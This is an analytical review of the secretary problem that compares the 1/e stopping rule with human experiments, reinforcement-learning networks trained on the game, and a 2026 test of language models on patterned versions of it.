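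Seong ranks the rules separately for each distribution and concludes that the majority vote does best with exponentially distributed values. That must be chance, because each figure comes from 10,000 games and has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Bruss's odds algorithm derives the optimal cutoff rule in a different way, yet the success rates reported for the two differ by 1.2 points in the games with 50 normally distributed values (36.7% and 37.9%). The higher rate is above the theoretical maximum of 37.4%.

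An agent's rule can be identified much faster from its choices than from its wins. Qiao and Beling simulated agents that used the cutoff, record-counting and gap rules, and trained classifiers that always recognised which rule an agent was following. Telling apart agents that used the same rule with different settings was harder. For cutoff agents with three different cutoffs, grouping them by their raw choices scored 0.06 after one game and 0.95 after 81, on a scale where 0 means no match with the true groups and 1 a perfect match. Inferring the rewards that would make each agent's choices sensible, and then grouping the agents by those rewards, scored 0.55 after one game and 1.0 after 81. The simulated agents followed their rules faithfully apart from some random variation in the settings, but people and language models may switch rules between games or follow none of the three.

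### What a fair test has to fix

The benchmark must be the exact optimal success rate for the number of applicants in the test. With 20 applicants, the formula gives 38.4%, so using the long-queue limit of 36.8% understates the optimum by 1.6 points. An error of that size is most of what an agent loses by rejecting the first half of a long queue. Published tables are not always reliable. Rapoport and colleagues, for example, list 38.9% for 20 applicants.

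The experimenter also has to decide what the agent sees and keep this the same throughout the experiment. If the agent sees values drawn from the same distribution in every game, the benchmark rises from game to game because the agent can learn the distribution. Goldstein and colleagues tracked that rise with an ideal learner, which knows the best thresholds as percentiles from the start but has to estimate each value's percentile from the values it has already seen. The ideal learner does as well as the best rank-only rule in its first game, and by the seventh game at the latest it wins as often as a player who knows the distribution. It is therefore fairer to compare an agent's third game with the ideal learner's third game than with the optimum for either rank-only play or a known distribution.

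The instructions have to state the reward and the rules completely, because an agent that fills a gap with a reasonable guess may play a different game well. For example, if each applicant turns down an offer half the time, the best cutoff in long games is 25%. If the prize for the best applicant shrinks steadily to zero by the end of the queue, Demers calculates that optimal play stops after 52.7% of the queue, on average. In the standard game, an agent with that average would seem to stop too early.

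Random order affects the win rate more than the choice among sensible rules does. Seong also ran the eight rules on values that were each half the previous value plus random noise, so neighbouring applicants tended to be alike. With 50 applicants, the win rates fell from about 37% to between 29.8% and 31.2%. An experimenter who took the queues from real data with a similar pattern, such as daily prices, might blame the agent for a loss caused by the order.

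The agent may already know the 37% rule. Disguising the task, as Goldstein and colleagues did, makes the rule harder to look up but doesn't help if the agent still recognises the problem. Changing the reward is a better check. Suppose that hiring the best applicant scores 1, hiring anyone else scores −1, and hiring nobody scores 0. In long games, the best rule then rejects the first 61% of applicants and averages 0.21 per game, while an agent that follows the 37% rule averages 0.10.

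## How people compare with the rule

People who see only ranks usually stop too early, and practice doesn't seem to help them. People who see values improve within a few games if the values keep coming from the same distribution, and they soon win more often than the best rank-only player.

### Early stopping when people see only ranks

Seale and Rapoport (1997), in *Sequential Decision Making with Relative Ranks*, gave volunteers queues of 40 and 80 applicants and showed them only relative ranks. The best rule rejects the first 15 of 40 applicants, or the first 29 of 80, and wins a little over 37% of games either way. The volunteers tended to accept someone sooner than this rule does. Of the simple rules that Seale and Rapoport fitted to each volunteer's choices, a cutoff rule fit best when its cutoff could differ from the optimal one. This suggests that people used roughly the right kind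 of rule but set the cutoff too low.

With 40 applicants, a cutoff of 10 wins 35.6% of games, only two percentage points less than the best cutoff, 15. Players can't notice a gap that small from their own wins and losses, so it is not surprising that Seale and Rapoport found no evidence of learning.

### Why people stop early

Volunteers may treat the time and effort of interviewing as a search cost, even when the experimenter doesn't charge for it. Seale and Rapoport found in a computer simulation that their volunteers' choices matched optimal play better when the simulation included a search cost of 1%. If this means 1% of the prize per interview, the best cutoff for 40 applicants falls from 15 to 7. For 80 applicants, the same cost makes it best to take the first one, since interviewing everybody would use up 80% of the prize. If volunteers apply a constant cost per interview, they should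 therefore choose extremely early in long queues, which an experimenter could test by varying the number of applicants.

A hidden cost also can't explain why people sometimes search for too long. In *Consumer Sequential Search*, Zwick, Rapoport and colleagues (2003) charged people for each further option and let them try to go back to earlier ones. Teodorescu, Sang and Todd (2018), in *Post-decision search in repeated and variable environments*, list this experiment among several in which people searched too much because the best amount was very small.

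People may also stop early because they misjudge the odds. When experimenters ask volunteers to estimate probabilities, the volunteers tend to overrate the absolute quality of early applicants and give too little thought to the ones they haven't seen. That would be enough to produce early stopping. With 20 applicants, for example, a record in position 5 has a 25% chance of being the best, but a player who thinks the chance is 40% will accept instead of going on.

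Some early stopping would occur even if people's mistakes were unbiased. Suppose a player uses the best cutoff for 20 applicants, 7, but makes the wrong choice at one record in ten. This player stops at position 12.1 on average, instead of 14.7, and accepts one of the first seven applicants in 23% of games. The average falls because wrongly accepting a record ends the game, while wrongly rejecting one lets it continue. Researchers who fitted a model with random errors to two existing sets of results concluded that such errors explain some but not all of the early stopping. Random errors could also explain the excessive searches, because a player who should stop almost immediately has little chance to stop too soon.

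The reward may also affect when people stop. In Hsiao and Kemp's *The effect of incentive structure on search in the secretary problem* (2020), people searched for longer when only the best option earned anything. Outside the laboratory, a good applicant is nearly always worth something even if they aren't the best, so it makes sense to stop earlier, and volunteers may bring some of that habit to the experiment.

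### Players who know the distribution

Lee, O'Connor and Welsh (2004), in *Decision-Making on the Full Information Secretary Problem*, showed ten people actual values and told them the values were spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each person played 20 games with 10 values, then 20 with 20 values and 20 with 50. They won a game only if they chose the highest value.

| Values per game | Average win rate | Range across players | Known-distribution optimum |
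|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54.5% | 40–70% | 60.9% |
| 20 | 47.0% | 35–65% | 59.4% |
| 50 | 43.0% | 20–55% | 58.6% |

Every average is above the rank-only optimum, so the players used the values. They also fell further behind the known-distribution optimum as the games got longer. Individual players won between 33% and 62% of their 60 games. Some of this spread is luck, since the win rates of ten equally good players would have a standard deviation of up to about 6.5 points. The actual standard deviation was 8.9 points.

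Lee and colleagues compared how well three rules fit each player's choices: a cutoff rule, a single fixed threshold, and the optimal falling thresholds, all shifted up or down by the same amount. A flexible rule can fit almost any behaviour, so they used a method that penalises flexibility. This helped the cutoff rule, which could produce only 9 different patterns of choices in the games with 10 values, compared with 78 for the shifted thresholds. The cutoff rule was still the worst of the three for almost every player. The two threshold rules did about equally well, and when the evidence strongly favoured one of them for a player, it mostly favoured the same one in games of other lengths.

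The players who fitted the falling thresholds always set them too low, by an average of 5.1 points with 10 values and 1.9 points with 50. Whether these players were better calibrated in the longer games, as Lee and colleagues suggest, depends on how the error is measured. At the start of a 10-value game, the expected number of remaining values above the optimal threshold is about 0.8, and the players' lower threshold raises it to 1.2. With 50 values, their threshold raises it from about 0.8 to about 1.7. Near the top of the range, a small error in points leads players to accept many more values that later turn out not to be the highest.

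The same thing happened to players with a fixed threshold. With 50 values, their average threshold was 94.6, which wins 44% of games. The best threshold is 97.2, which wins 53%.

People do not seem to improve with practice. Lee (2006), in *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Human Decision-Making on an Optimal Stopping Problem*, again told players the distribution, found that they used thresholds, and noted their lack of learning. Campbell and Lee (2006), in *The Effect of Feedback and Financial Reward on Human Performance*, tried to encourage learning with richer feedback and money, but reported that "there is no evidence people learn to perform better in any condition".

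Their experiment could have missed some learning. *Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2019) points out that it had only 12 to 14 players per condition and compared the first 40 games with the second and third 40. With 13 players, each block contains 520 games, so an improvement between blocks would need to be about 9 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Quick learning would also be hard to detect because it would happen within the first block. A player who starts 25 points below their final level and closes the gap steadily over ten games averages only about 3 points below that level over the first 40.

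### The evil dictator game

Goldstein and colleagues studied how people play when they don't know the distribution at first but can learn it. They put a game online and advertised it on a blog, in a newsletter and on a website. The 6,537 players were unpaid and played 48,336 games. Half the players played at least five games, and about a tenth played 16 or more.

In the game, an evil dictator has captured the player and set out a row of boxes, each with a different amount of money. The player opens the boxes one at a time and must stop right after opening the one with the most money. The dictator kills anyone who stops at any other time. The screen marked each record, and a warning appeared if a player tried to stop on a box with less money than an earlier one. After every game, players saw what was in all the boxes, including the unopened ones.

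Each player stayed in one of six conditions for every game, with either 7 or 15 boxes and one of three distributions of amounts. In the "low" distribution, most amounts were below $10 million and a few were much larger. The "medium" distribution was uniform from 0 to $100 million. In the "high" distribution, most amounts were just under $100 million, so with 15 boxes the best exceeded the second best by only about $80,000 on average. Players did not know about the distributions. A perfect player would win equally often with all three.

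In their first games, players won much less often than the rank-only optimum, which is 41% with 7 boxes and 39% with 15. They matched it by about the second game and then exceeded it by 10 to 15 percentage points. Over the first ten games, their win rate rose by about 25 points, ending 5 to 10 points below the known-distribution optima of 62.2% and 59.9%, respectively.

Players improved in all six conditions, but they won least often with the high distribution because they more often stopped before reaching the highest amount. When every box holds around $99 million, players may struggle to believe that a slightly better one is worth risking everything for.

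The average search became shorter by a quarter to a third of a box over the first eight games, even though stopping before the highest amount was the most common way to lose even in the first game. Players also made the opposite mistake of searching too long, and they corrected it faster. In first games, they continued at least a quarter of the time when the value in front of them was above the optimal threshold, and stopped about a quarter of the time when it was below. By the second to fourth games, the probability of stopping at the threshold itself was close to one half, as it should be for a player who is unsure but unbiased. In later games, the probability of stopping rose at the threshold almost as sharply as it would under perfect play.

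The win rate could also rise because weak players quit early. To check this, Goldstein and colleagues looked only at people who had played at least seven games. Within this group, the same people played each of the first seven games, so drop-outs couldn't change the average. This group's curves looked very similar to those for all players, so most of the improvement must come from learning.

### A comparison agent that learns the distribution

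Players in their first game cannot know whether $40 million is a high value, so Goldstein and colleagues compared players with an ideal learner. This agent starts with the optimal thresholds as percentiles but has to learn which dollar amounts they correspond to. It remembers every value it has seen in every game and makes no mistakes.

The agent estimates a value's percentile by counting the lower values it has seen, adding half the number of equal values (including the value itself), and dividing by the total number seen so far. The first value it ever sees is estimated at 0.5. If the second is higher, it gets 0.75 and the first drops to 0.25. The agent stops at a record whose estimated percentile is above the threshold for that position.

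In a first game with 7 boxes, this works out as follows.

| Position of the record | Estimated percentile | Optimal threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.878 | Go on |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.856 | Go on |
| 3 | 0.833 | 0.825 | Stop |
| 4 | 0.875 | 0.776 | Stop |

The agent also stops at any record after position 4. It therefore rejects the first two boxes and takes the next record, which is the best cutoff rule for seven applicants. With 15 boxes, the estimate first passes the threshold at position 6, so the agent rejects the first five, which is again the best cutoff. The agent has no built-in cutoff rule. In the first game, a record's estimated percentile depends only on its position, so the agent's choices can depend only on ranks.

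From the second game on, the agent can compare the first box with the values it remembers, and its win rate climbs steeply over the first three games.

In their first games, people won less often than the agent and made larger mistakes. They stopped on values far below the threshold and passed up values far above it, which the agent never did, even in its first game. The agent did make some smaller mistakes early on, so some apparent errors, judged by the final thresholds, are unavoidable while a player is still learning the distribution. People approached those thresholds more slowly than the agent.

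The agent's performance is not a strict upper limit. Goldstein and colleagues note that the agent isn't an optimal Bayesian learner and that they know of no practical method for building one. A person who happened to guess the shape of the distribution correctly might do better than the agent in the first few games.

### Which rules the players used

Goldstein and colleagues also fitted six models of behaviour to the choices. In one, players stop at a record with a probability that depends on its position but not on its value. The cutoff rule is a special case, with a probability of zero up to the cutoff and one after it. The others were a cutoff rule with occasional mistakes, a record-counting rule with occasional mistakes, and three threshold models, which had one threshold for the whole game, one for each half, or one for each box. They estimated each model on some of the choices and tested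 it on the rest, so that fitting noise would not improve a more flexible model's score.

The model that ignores values best described players' first games and, with 15 boxes, their second games too. After that, the model with a separate threshold for each box was always the best description, and the model that counts records was the worst. Players therefore seem to have started with something like rank-only play, which is sensible for someone who can't yet tell a high value from a low one, and moved to thresholds once they could.

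The estimated thresholds in the 7-box games were also close to optimal. From the second game on, they fell steadily as the game progressed, as the optimal thresholds do. After four games, the optimal threshold was within the margin of error for every box, although it was outside the margin again for one or two boxes between the fifth game and the eighth.

These thresholds describe the players as a group, because the model assumes that everyone in the same game number uses the same set. If half the players aimed too high and half too low, the estimates could still be close to optimal. For this reason, Lee and colleagues had fitted each person separately, and they found that people differed in both the kind of threshold they used and its level. Other research found that such differences were stable across game lengths among 101 people who played games with 5 and 10 values.

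Most players were probably trying to win from the start, so deliberate exploration probably doesn't explain their change of rule. If they had spent their first games finding out what the boxes contain, they should have opened nearly all of them. They did open slightly more than in later games, but the most common result of a first game was still a stop before the highest amount.

### Misleading feedback

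Players learned all this from wins and losses, which were often misleading feedback. In a 7-box game, the threshold for stopping at the first box is the 87.8th percentile. Stopping there with a value at the 80th percentile is a mistake, but it still wins 26% of the time, while correctly stopping at the 90th percentile loses 47% of the time.

Goldstein and colleagues examined how winning despite stopping too early or too late affected players' later games. Among players who had stopped too late in their first game, those who won were less willing to stop in their second game than those who lost. Among players who had stopped too early, those who won were more willing to stop in their second game than those who lost. By the fifth game, the groups were indistinguishable, so a lucky mistake delayed learning by a few games but had no lasting effect.

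### Why some experiments found learning and others didn't

The studies differed in what players could learn. Seale and Rapoport's volunteers saw no values, so they couldn't learn a distribution. Lee's players knew the distribution before they began. Only the players in the evil dictator game started without knowing the distribution and could learn it by playing. Goldstein and colleagues offer this difference as one reason the results seem to contradict each other, along with the small samples and wide blocks of games in earlier work.

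The win rates support this explanation. Lee and colleagues' players won 54.5% of their games with 10 values, 6.4 points below the optimum. The players in the dictator game finished 5 to 10 points below the optimum for their game. People who are told the distribution seem to start about where the others end up, and neither group reaches the optimum. An experiment from 1970 fits the same pattern. Rapoport and Tversky had seven people watch 15,600 draws from the distributions over several weeks before they played, and judged their performance to be optimal in two-thirds of the tasks.

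A later experiment with paid volunteers found more limited learning. Wong, Nelson and Schooler (2017), in *Sequential search behavior changes according to distribution shape*, used a game with 25 cards and three distributions. Volunteers had to win at least four of ten training rounds to reach the ten test rounds, which paid five cents per win. Of the 208 people who started, 155 finished. They chose higher cards in the test than in training, but searched for about as long and still stopped earlier than the optimal rule.

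They also seemed to search longer when high cards were rare than when high cards were common or evenly spread, although the optimal search length is the same in all three cases. The evidence is mixed, since one statistical test showed a difference and another didn't, and Kahan, Rapoport and Jones found no effect of the distribution's shape in 1967. But the pattern agrees with the dictator game, where players stopped too early most often when nearly all the amounts were high. People would make this mistake if they settled for a value that was good in absolute terms instead of judging it purely by its percentile.

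Teodorescu and colleagues' results suggest that people may learn more than the distribution. Their players turned over cards at a cost of 5 points each and received the value of the card they chose, so the optimal strategy was not close to the 1/e rule. After choosing, players could look at further cards for free. Many did so even when they knew they would not see the deck again and so could not use what they learned about its values. In the main experiments, the researchers controlled who saw the later cards. Players who saw them played better in later rounds, which used decks with new ranges of values, and looked at more cards before settling on a threshold.

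This is learning about how long to search, which carries over from one distribution to another. The players in the dictator game saw every box at the end, and this similar information may have helped them improve. Campbell and Lee's richer feedback produced no such benefit, but their players already knew the distribution and didn't need to sample values before setting a threshold. Nobody has separated the two effects in the standard game. An experimenter could do so by hiding the unopened boxes from half the players, or by changing the distribution after ten games and measuring how much of the improvement remains.

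People may not have thresholds in mind at all. *Cognitive models of sequential choice in the optimal stopping task* describes a simulated learner that stores its past choices with their results. It judges a new value by what happened in similar situations, taking into account the value and how far away the end is. The model contains no thresholds, but simulations of 56 people with it reproduced both their choices and the thresholds that researchers had inferred from those choices. At a talk on the model, one listener objected that it improves through feedback, whereas people in Lee's experiments hadn't learned.

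## Neural networks trained by reinforcement learning

In 2019 Kong and colleagues trained small neural networks to play the secretary problem by trial and error. Without being programmed with the rule, the networks learned to reject roughly the first 37% of applicants and then accept the next record, meaning an applicant better than all earlier ones. But the designers had given most of the networks either the highest value so far or a signal that marked each record, which left much less of the rule to learn.

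### The game as a training task

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to earn more of them. The designer chooses what the agent observes at each step (the state), what it can do, and what earns a reward. Kong and colleagues made these choices:

- The state is a pair of numbers: the fraction of the queue seen so far, i/n, and a signal about the present applicant.
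- The actions are accept and reject.
- The reward comes only at the end of the queue. It is +1 if the agent accepted the best applicant and −1 otherwise.

Accepting nobody also earns −1, so the average reward is twice the win rate minus 1, and the rule that maximises the win rate also maximises the average reward. A reward of 0 for accepting nobody would have raised the best cutoff.

The networks were feedforward, meaning they calculate their output from the current input alone, so the state had to contain everything relevant about the earlier applicants. In the rank-only version, the only information needed about them is whether the current applicant is better than all of them.

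Using the fraction i/n instead of the position i also lets one network play games of any length. A network that starts accepting records at i/n = 0.37 does so after 37 applicants out of 100 and after 740 out of 2,000.

### Learning from one late reward

A network of this kind outputs a probability for each action. REINFORCE, the training method in the 2019 experiment, plays a batch of games with those probabilities and then changes the network's weights according to the results:

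change in weights ∝ reward × sum, over the game's decisions, of the gradient of ln(probability of the action taken)

The update makes every action taken in a game more likely in the same situation after a win and less likely after a loss. Good actions appear in more wins than bad ones do, so their probabilities should rise over many games.

This is slow because the reward says nothing about which decision mattered. With 100 applicants, the best rule makes about 74 decisions per game, and fewer than five of them concern records. REINFORCE gives all 74 the same credit or blame. The result is also mostly luck. Accepting a record in position 30 wins 30% of the time, and going on wins 37.1%. Telling these apart reliably takes about 700 tries of each, and position 30 holds a record in only one game in 30, so this comparison alone would need some 42,000 games. (A network can manage with fewer, because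 what it learns at position 30 also affects its choices at positions 29 and 31.)

At the start of training, the agent loses nearly every game, so nearly every update discourages the actions it took. Many versions of the method therefore subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected reward, from the actual reward and learn from the difference. *Artificial Intelligence for Operations Research* (2024) describes baselines that the agent learns along with its policy and reports that they usually improve results.

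Stopping problems are also hard to learn because random play usually ends early. An untrained network that accepts each applicant with probability one half will reach position 38 about once in 140 billion games, so it gets almost no experience of the positions where it should accept. Fathan and Delage (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping with Application in Financial Engineering*, found the same bias towards early stopping when they trained networks to decide when to exercise financial options. During training, they drew one random stopping time for each game instead of a random action at each step, which spread the agent's experience evenly over the positions.

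A trainer who has the complete queue can avoid much of this. *Sample Efficient Policy Search for Optimal Stopping Domains* (2017) points out that one full-length sequence gives a sample result for every stopping policy. For example, a single queue of 100 applicants shows whether each possible cutoff would have won. In a simulated secretary problem, the trainer always has the complete queue, because it is needed to check whether the agent picked the best applicant. Outside a simulation, as Fathan and Delage note, an employer who has stopped may never see the remaining applicants.

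### The 2019 networks

The networks in the 2019 experiment had three hidden layers of 50 units each and about 5,400 adjustable weights, which is very small by present standards. Kong and colleagues updated the weights after every 50 games. They began with 10 applicants, waited until the network played well, and then lengthened the queue by about 10 at a time. Short queues help with early stopping, because even an agent that accepts half the time at random reaches position 4 in one game out of eight. Training for this problem and the paper's two others often took less than a day or two on a single machine.

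They tried four kinds of signal about the present applicant:

1. A 1 if the applicant is a record and a 0 if not.
2. The applicant's percentile among those seen so far, with 1.0 for a record.
3. The applicant's value, always drawn from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1.
4. The applicant's value, drawn from a uniform distribution whose endpoints change from game to game, together with the highest earlier value.

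The rank-only optimum is a suitable benchmark for the first two inputs, and for the fourth input when games are long. The table gives its exact values beside the networks' results.

| Applicants | Rank-only optimum | Record signal | Percentile | Changing distributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 39.9% | – | 39.6% | 40.4% |
| 20 | 38.4% | – | 38.6% | 36.6% |
| 50 | 37.4% | – | 37.1% | 33.1% |
| 100 | 37.1% | 37.1% | 35.8% | 26.7% |
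| 2,000 | 36.8% | 37.2% | – | – |

The networks' scores vary by one to two percentage points from run to run, about as much as chance would produce in runs of 1,000 games. If each figure averages ten such runs, as Kong and colleagues state for the third input, its standard error is about half a point. An error of that size is enough to explain why two figures in the first two network columns exceed the optimum.

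### Record signals and percentiles

With the record signal, the network matched the optimum at 100 applicants and did as well with 2,000, although it had trained on queues of no more than 100. The win rate alone is weak evidence that the network learned the 1/e rule, because any cutoff from about 28% to 45% of the queue comes within a percentage point of the optimum. Better evidence comes from a plot showing that the network's probability of accepting a record jumped from low to high at around 1/e of the way through the queue.

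But this network only had to learn to reject every applicant marked 0 and to find the point at which to start accepting applicants marked 1. A program that tried all 100 cutoffs on simulated queues would have found the same answer. The result is still somewhat impressive, because nobody specified that the rule should have a single cutoff, and a network of this size could have produced a much messier rule.

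The percentile contains the record signal, because only records score 1.0, but it also contains information that the optimal rule doesn't use. With up to 50 applicants, the network's win rate was indistinguishable from the optimum. With 100, it was 1.3 points lower, which is probably not due to chance. A misplaced cutoff could explain this only if it were as low as 27 or as high as 47. Another possible cause is that records are harder to recognise in long queues. An applicant who is second best so far has a percentile of about 0.9 in position 10 but 0.99 in position 100, and the network has to treat 0.99 very differently from 1.0.

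### Values from one distribution

When the values always come from the same distribution, the agent can learn which values are high, and the higher known-distribution optimum applies.

| Applicants | Known-distribution optimum | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60.9% | 58.4% |
| 20 | 59.4% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 58.6% | 55.1% |
| 100 | about 58% | 53.0% |

Kong and colleagues conclude that the network learned the optimal rule "qualitatively", meaning that its thresholds fall as the queue goes on. The win rates support this with 10 applicants, since the best fixed threshold wins only about 54% of those games, but they offer little support with 100, because a fixed threshold already wins about 52%.

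Comparing the network with this optimum is also a little unfair. Kong and colleagues describe the optimal rule as taking the first value above the current threshold. The actual rule, which Goldenshluger and Malinovsky derive again as a special case of their general result, also requires the value to be the highest so far. Suppose an agent with three applicants to come rejects a value of 0.77, just under the threshold of 0.776, and the next value is 0.72. This is above the new threshold of 0.690, but the optimal rule rejects it because it is lower than 0.77 and so can't be the highest. The network received only the position and the present value and had no memory of earlier values, so it could not check this requirement.

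This omission matters more when the queue is long. With three applicants, the best rule that uses only the position and the present value wins 68.0% of games, compared with 68.4% for the full optimum. In long games, such a rule can win about 56%, compared with 58.0% for the full optimum. So roughly two of the five percentage points that the network lost with 100 applicants come from what the designers left out of its state, and the other three come from the network falling short of the best rule possible with that state.

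### Values from changing distributions

For the fourth input, Kong and colleagues drew two random numbers between 0 and 1 for each game and then drew all the applicants' values uniformly between them. This input comes closest to the original problem, because a value of 0.6 may be excellent in one game and poor in the next. They wanted the training games to vary too much for the network to rely on any one distribution. The network again waited for a while and then accepted values above the highest so far. Its threshold was again near 1/e, which they call "somewhat surprising".

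This result is less surprising given the theory of uniform distributions with unknown endpoints. Correa and colleagues note that 1/e remains the best possible guarantee when the endpoints are unknown and chosen at random in a suitable way. The 2019 experiment didn't quite meet this condition, because both endpoints had to lie between 0 and 1. A value of 0.98 is therefore likely to be near the top of its range. With two applicants, an agent that accepts the first whenever its value exceeds 0.5 wins 59.7% of these games, compared with at most 50% using ranks alone. The advantage fades in longer games, since the applicants already seen soon reveal more about the range than the fixed limits do. Any learner that did well in a long game should therefore have ended up with a threshold near 1/e.

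The network did poorly in long games, though, winning only 26.7% of those with 100 applicants, more than ten points below the optimum. Kong and colleagues report this figure in an appendix, while the main text emphasises the threshold. The two results conflict if the network was following the 1/e rule, which would have won 37% of these games. A plain cutoff rule would win as rarely as the network did only if it rejected about the first 13 applicants or the first 67.

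The likeliest explanation is that the network had the right cutoff but accepted some applicants who were not records. It had to compare two numbers, the present value and the highest so far, and in long queues these can be extremely close. The best of 10 applicants exceeds the second best by 0.03 on average in these games, and the best of 100 by only 0.003. Small errors also add up over a long queue, since each applicant after the cutoff is another chance to stop wrongly. Suppose an agent uses the best cutoff but also accepts 1.4% of the non-records it meets afterwards:

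| Applicants | Win rate with 1.4% wrong acceptances | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38.6% | 40.4% |
| 20 | 35.9% | 36.6% |
| 50 | 31.5% | 33.1% |
| 100 | 26.6% | 26.7% |

The pattern is similar, but other mistakes might also produce it. An experimenter could check by counting how often the network accepts an applicant slightly below the highest so far.

### What the designers supplied

Kong and colleagues say that "the models discover the classic algorithms". To apply the 1/e rule to a queue of raw values, an agent has to track its position, remember the highest value so far, compare each new value with it, and switch from rejecting to accepting at the right moment. The environment tracked position for every network. It also stored the highest value and made the comparison for the network with the record signal, and stored the highest value for the network with changing distributions. The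 switch was the only step that every network had to learn, and the networks found roughly the right point for it. The fourth network probably went wrong in the comparison.

The researchers call the running maximum a "hint" and leave its removal to future work, in which the agent would have to learn to track the maximum itself. A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, could in principle do this, but the researchers supplied the maximum because such networks were hard to train over long sequences.

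The same paper directly tests how much a supplied memory can matter, using a knapsack problem. The agent had to fill a knapsack with items from one of two kinds of queue, each requiring a different standard for accepting items. One agent saw only the present item, its place in the queue and how full the knapsack was. It settled on one standard for both kinds of queue and reached 73% of the optimum. An agent that also received a running tally of the items so far from the environment reached 95%.

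The designers also chose the training games. *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training* (Zuzic, Wang and colleagues, 2020) argues that this was a weakness of the earlier work, because a network trained on a few hand-made hard cases can overfit to them and do badly on others, even much easier ones. Mehta and Sivakumar worked on both this paper and the 2019 experiment.

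An alternative method trains two networks against each other. One makes the decisions, and the other generates inputs on which the first does badly. The method saves the worst inputs found so far and keeps training the first network on them. The second network often gets stuck, so it is regularly restarted from scratch. On AdWords, the problem of dividing advertising space among advertisers with limited budgets, the decision network came close to the best known guarantee without any hand-made examples. It also matched the optimal strategy for ski rental, in which a skier must decide whether to keep renting or buy without knowing how long the season will last.

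Zuzic and colleagues did not try the secretary problem. If the player saw only whether each value was a record, and the values came in random order, the second network could not affect the win rate, because a given cutoff rule wins equally often on every set of values. If the player saw the raw values, the second network would have the much more interesting task of inventing numbers from which the player could learn almost nothing beyond their ranks, which Ferguson solved for the game of googol.

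### Stopping problems since then

Most other deep-learning work on stopping concerns finance, where the reward is an amount of money and the 1/e rule doesn't apply. Much of it avoids learning from a single late reward. *Deep optimal stopping* (2018) trains a network for each decision, working backwards from the final step, where the agent has to stop. Each network learns whether to stop or go on, given what the later networks do. The same backward calculation gave the best cutoff for 20 applicants, but with exact formulas instead of networks. Networks are useful when the state contains too many numbers for a table. *Deep Learning for the Multiple Optimal Stopping Problem* (2025) extends the approach to agents that can stop several times, and uses a single network to estimate the value of going on.

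Robbins' problem of minimising the average rank looks like a natural case for such methods because its best rule depends on every earlier value, as Bruss argued in a 2024 essay that included no implementation. Deep learning needs huge training sets, and random sequences of applicants can be generated without limit. He proposed starting from a good rule that ignores earlier values and training the network to learn when to depart from it. He set the challenge of achieving an average rank below 2.33 in very long games. A low average in short games would prove nothing, since the best possible average rank rises with the number of applicants.

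The follow-up by Brice and colleagues, which Bruss worked on, used no neural networks. They grouped the values into small intervals and worked backwards to calculate the best decisions. With 100 applicants, remembering the three best earlier values gave an average rank of 2.222, compared with 2.239 for the simple rule that ignores them. The calculation took about 45 hours. With 500 applicants, the approximation was too coarse, and even the main method's finest setting did worse than the simple rule (2.327 against 2.306). Trained networks may still be useful for very long games, where Bruss expected deep learning to help.

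Recent work that trains networks to select applicants has mostly replaced the goal of choosing the single best one. *Sequential Cohort Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) uses policy gradients, the family of methods that includes REINFORCE, to learn whom to admit to a group when each admission has a cost. Its neural policies achieved higher rewards than simpler logistic ones, especially under tighter constraints. But the reward depends on the whole group, so the result has no bearing on the 1/e rule. Researchers have also used the best-choice game to test language models, including a 20-value version that Mittal and colleagues built in 2026. A language model can keep every earlier value in its context, so the designer doesn't need to supply the running maximum.

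## How language models do as sequential choosers

Mittal and colleagues built the main published test of language models on the secretary problem, a set of games with hidden patterns in which the 1/e rule is usually the wrong strategy. The models often failed to notice or use the pattern, and training helped only with patterns they had practised. Nobody seems to have published a test on the rank-only version, so it is unclear how close language models come to the 1/e rule where it applies.

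### Ten games with one hidden pattern

In each game, 20 scores between 0 and 1 appear one at a time, and after each score the model answers "accept" or "continue". It must accept the last score if it gets that far. Accepting the highest score earns 1 point. Accepting any other score earns half the ratio of that score to the highest, so accepting 0.6 when the highest is 0.8 earns 0.375. The prompt identifies the game as the "Secretary Problem".

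A model plays ten games in a row, so a perfect total is 10 points. Its weights stay fixed, but its context still contains the earlier games, and the same pattern runs through all ten. There are four main patterns:

- The scores fall from first to last, so the first is always the best.
- The best score always comes second.
- The best score is above 0.6 and all the others are below it.
- The scores rise from first to last, so the last is always the best.

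Mittal and colleagues also varied how much help they gave the model. In the prompt, they either did not mention a pattern, hinted that there might be one, or described it. After each game, they gave the model either its result alone or its result and the winning score.

Even without help, a model that suspects a pattern can look for one by rejecting every score in the first game. It then sees all 20 scores in order and loses at most one point. If the scores fell during that game, it can accept the first score in each of the other nine games and finish with about 9 points.

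### What the 1/e rule would earn

For 20 applicants in random order, the best cutoff is 7. The table shows how this cutoff would do under each pattern. The totals assume the scores are otherwise spread evenly between 0 and 1. The last row is a fifth pattern that comes up in the training experiments.

| Pattern | What a cutoff of 7 accepts | Win rate | Average total over ten games |
|---|---|---|---|
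| Scores fall | The last and lowest score | 0% | 0.25 |
| Best always second | The last score | 0% | 2.5 |
| Scores rise | The eighth score | 0% | 2.0 |
| Only the best is above 0.6 | The next record, or the last score | 38.4% | At least 3.8 |
| Best always last, others in random order | The next record, or the last score | 36.8% | 6.6 |

When the scores fall or the best score comes second, the 1/e rule rejects the best score at the start, and no later score is a record. When the scores rise, every score is a record, so the rule takes the first one it can accept. The 0.6 pattern leaves the position of the best score to chance, so the rule wins as often as usual, but a model that has worked out the threshold can win every game.

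In ordinary random-order games with the same rewards, a cutoff of 7 would total about 5.9 points, though the partial credit makes a cutoff of 5 very slightly better. The suite therefore tests whether a model can adapt when the order is no longer random. A high total is almost no evidence of how closely the model would follow the 1/e rule in the standard game, and a model that followed the rule would do badly on the suite.

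### How three models missed the pattern

Mittal and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the prompt didn't mention a pattern, the models often played each game as if it were the first. They also did this in a number-guessing game, where they kept starting from the middle of the range even though the answer was always one of the same three numbers.

This is a little harsh as a test of the secretary game. The prompt names a well-known problem whose definition includes random order, so a model that took the name seriously had a reason not to look for a pattern. The researchers accept that an agent shouldn't normally invent hidden assumptions, but they argue that real work is full of regularities nobody mentions, and that an agent that ignores them won't improve with experience.

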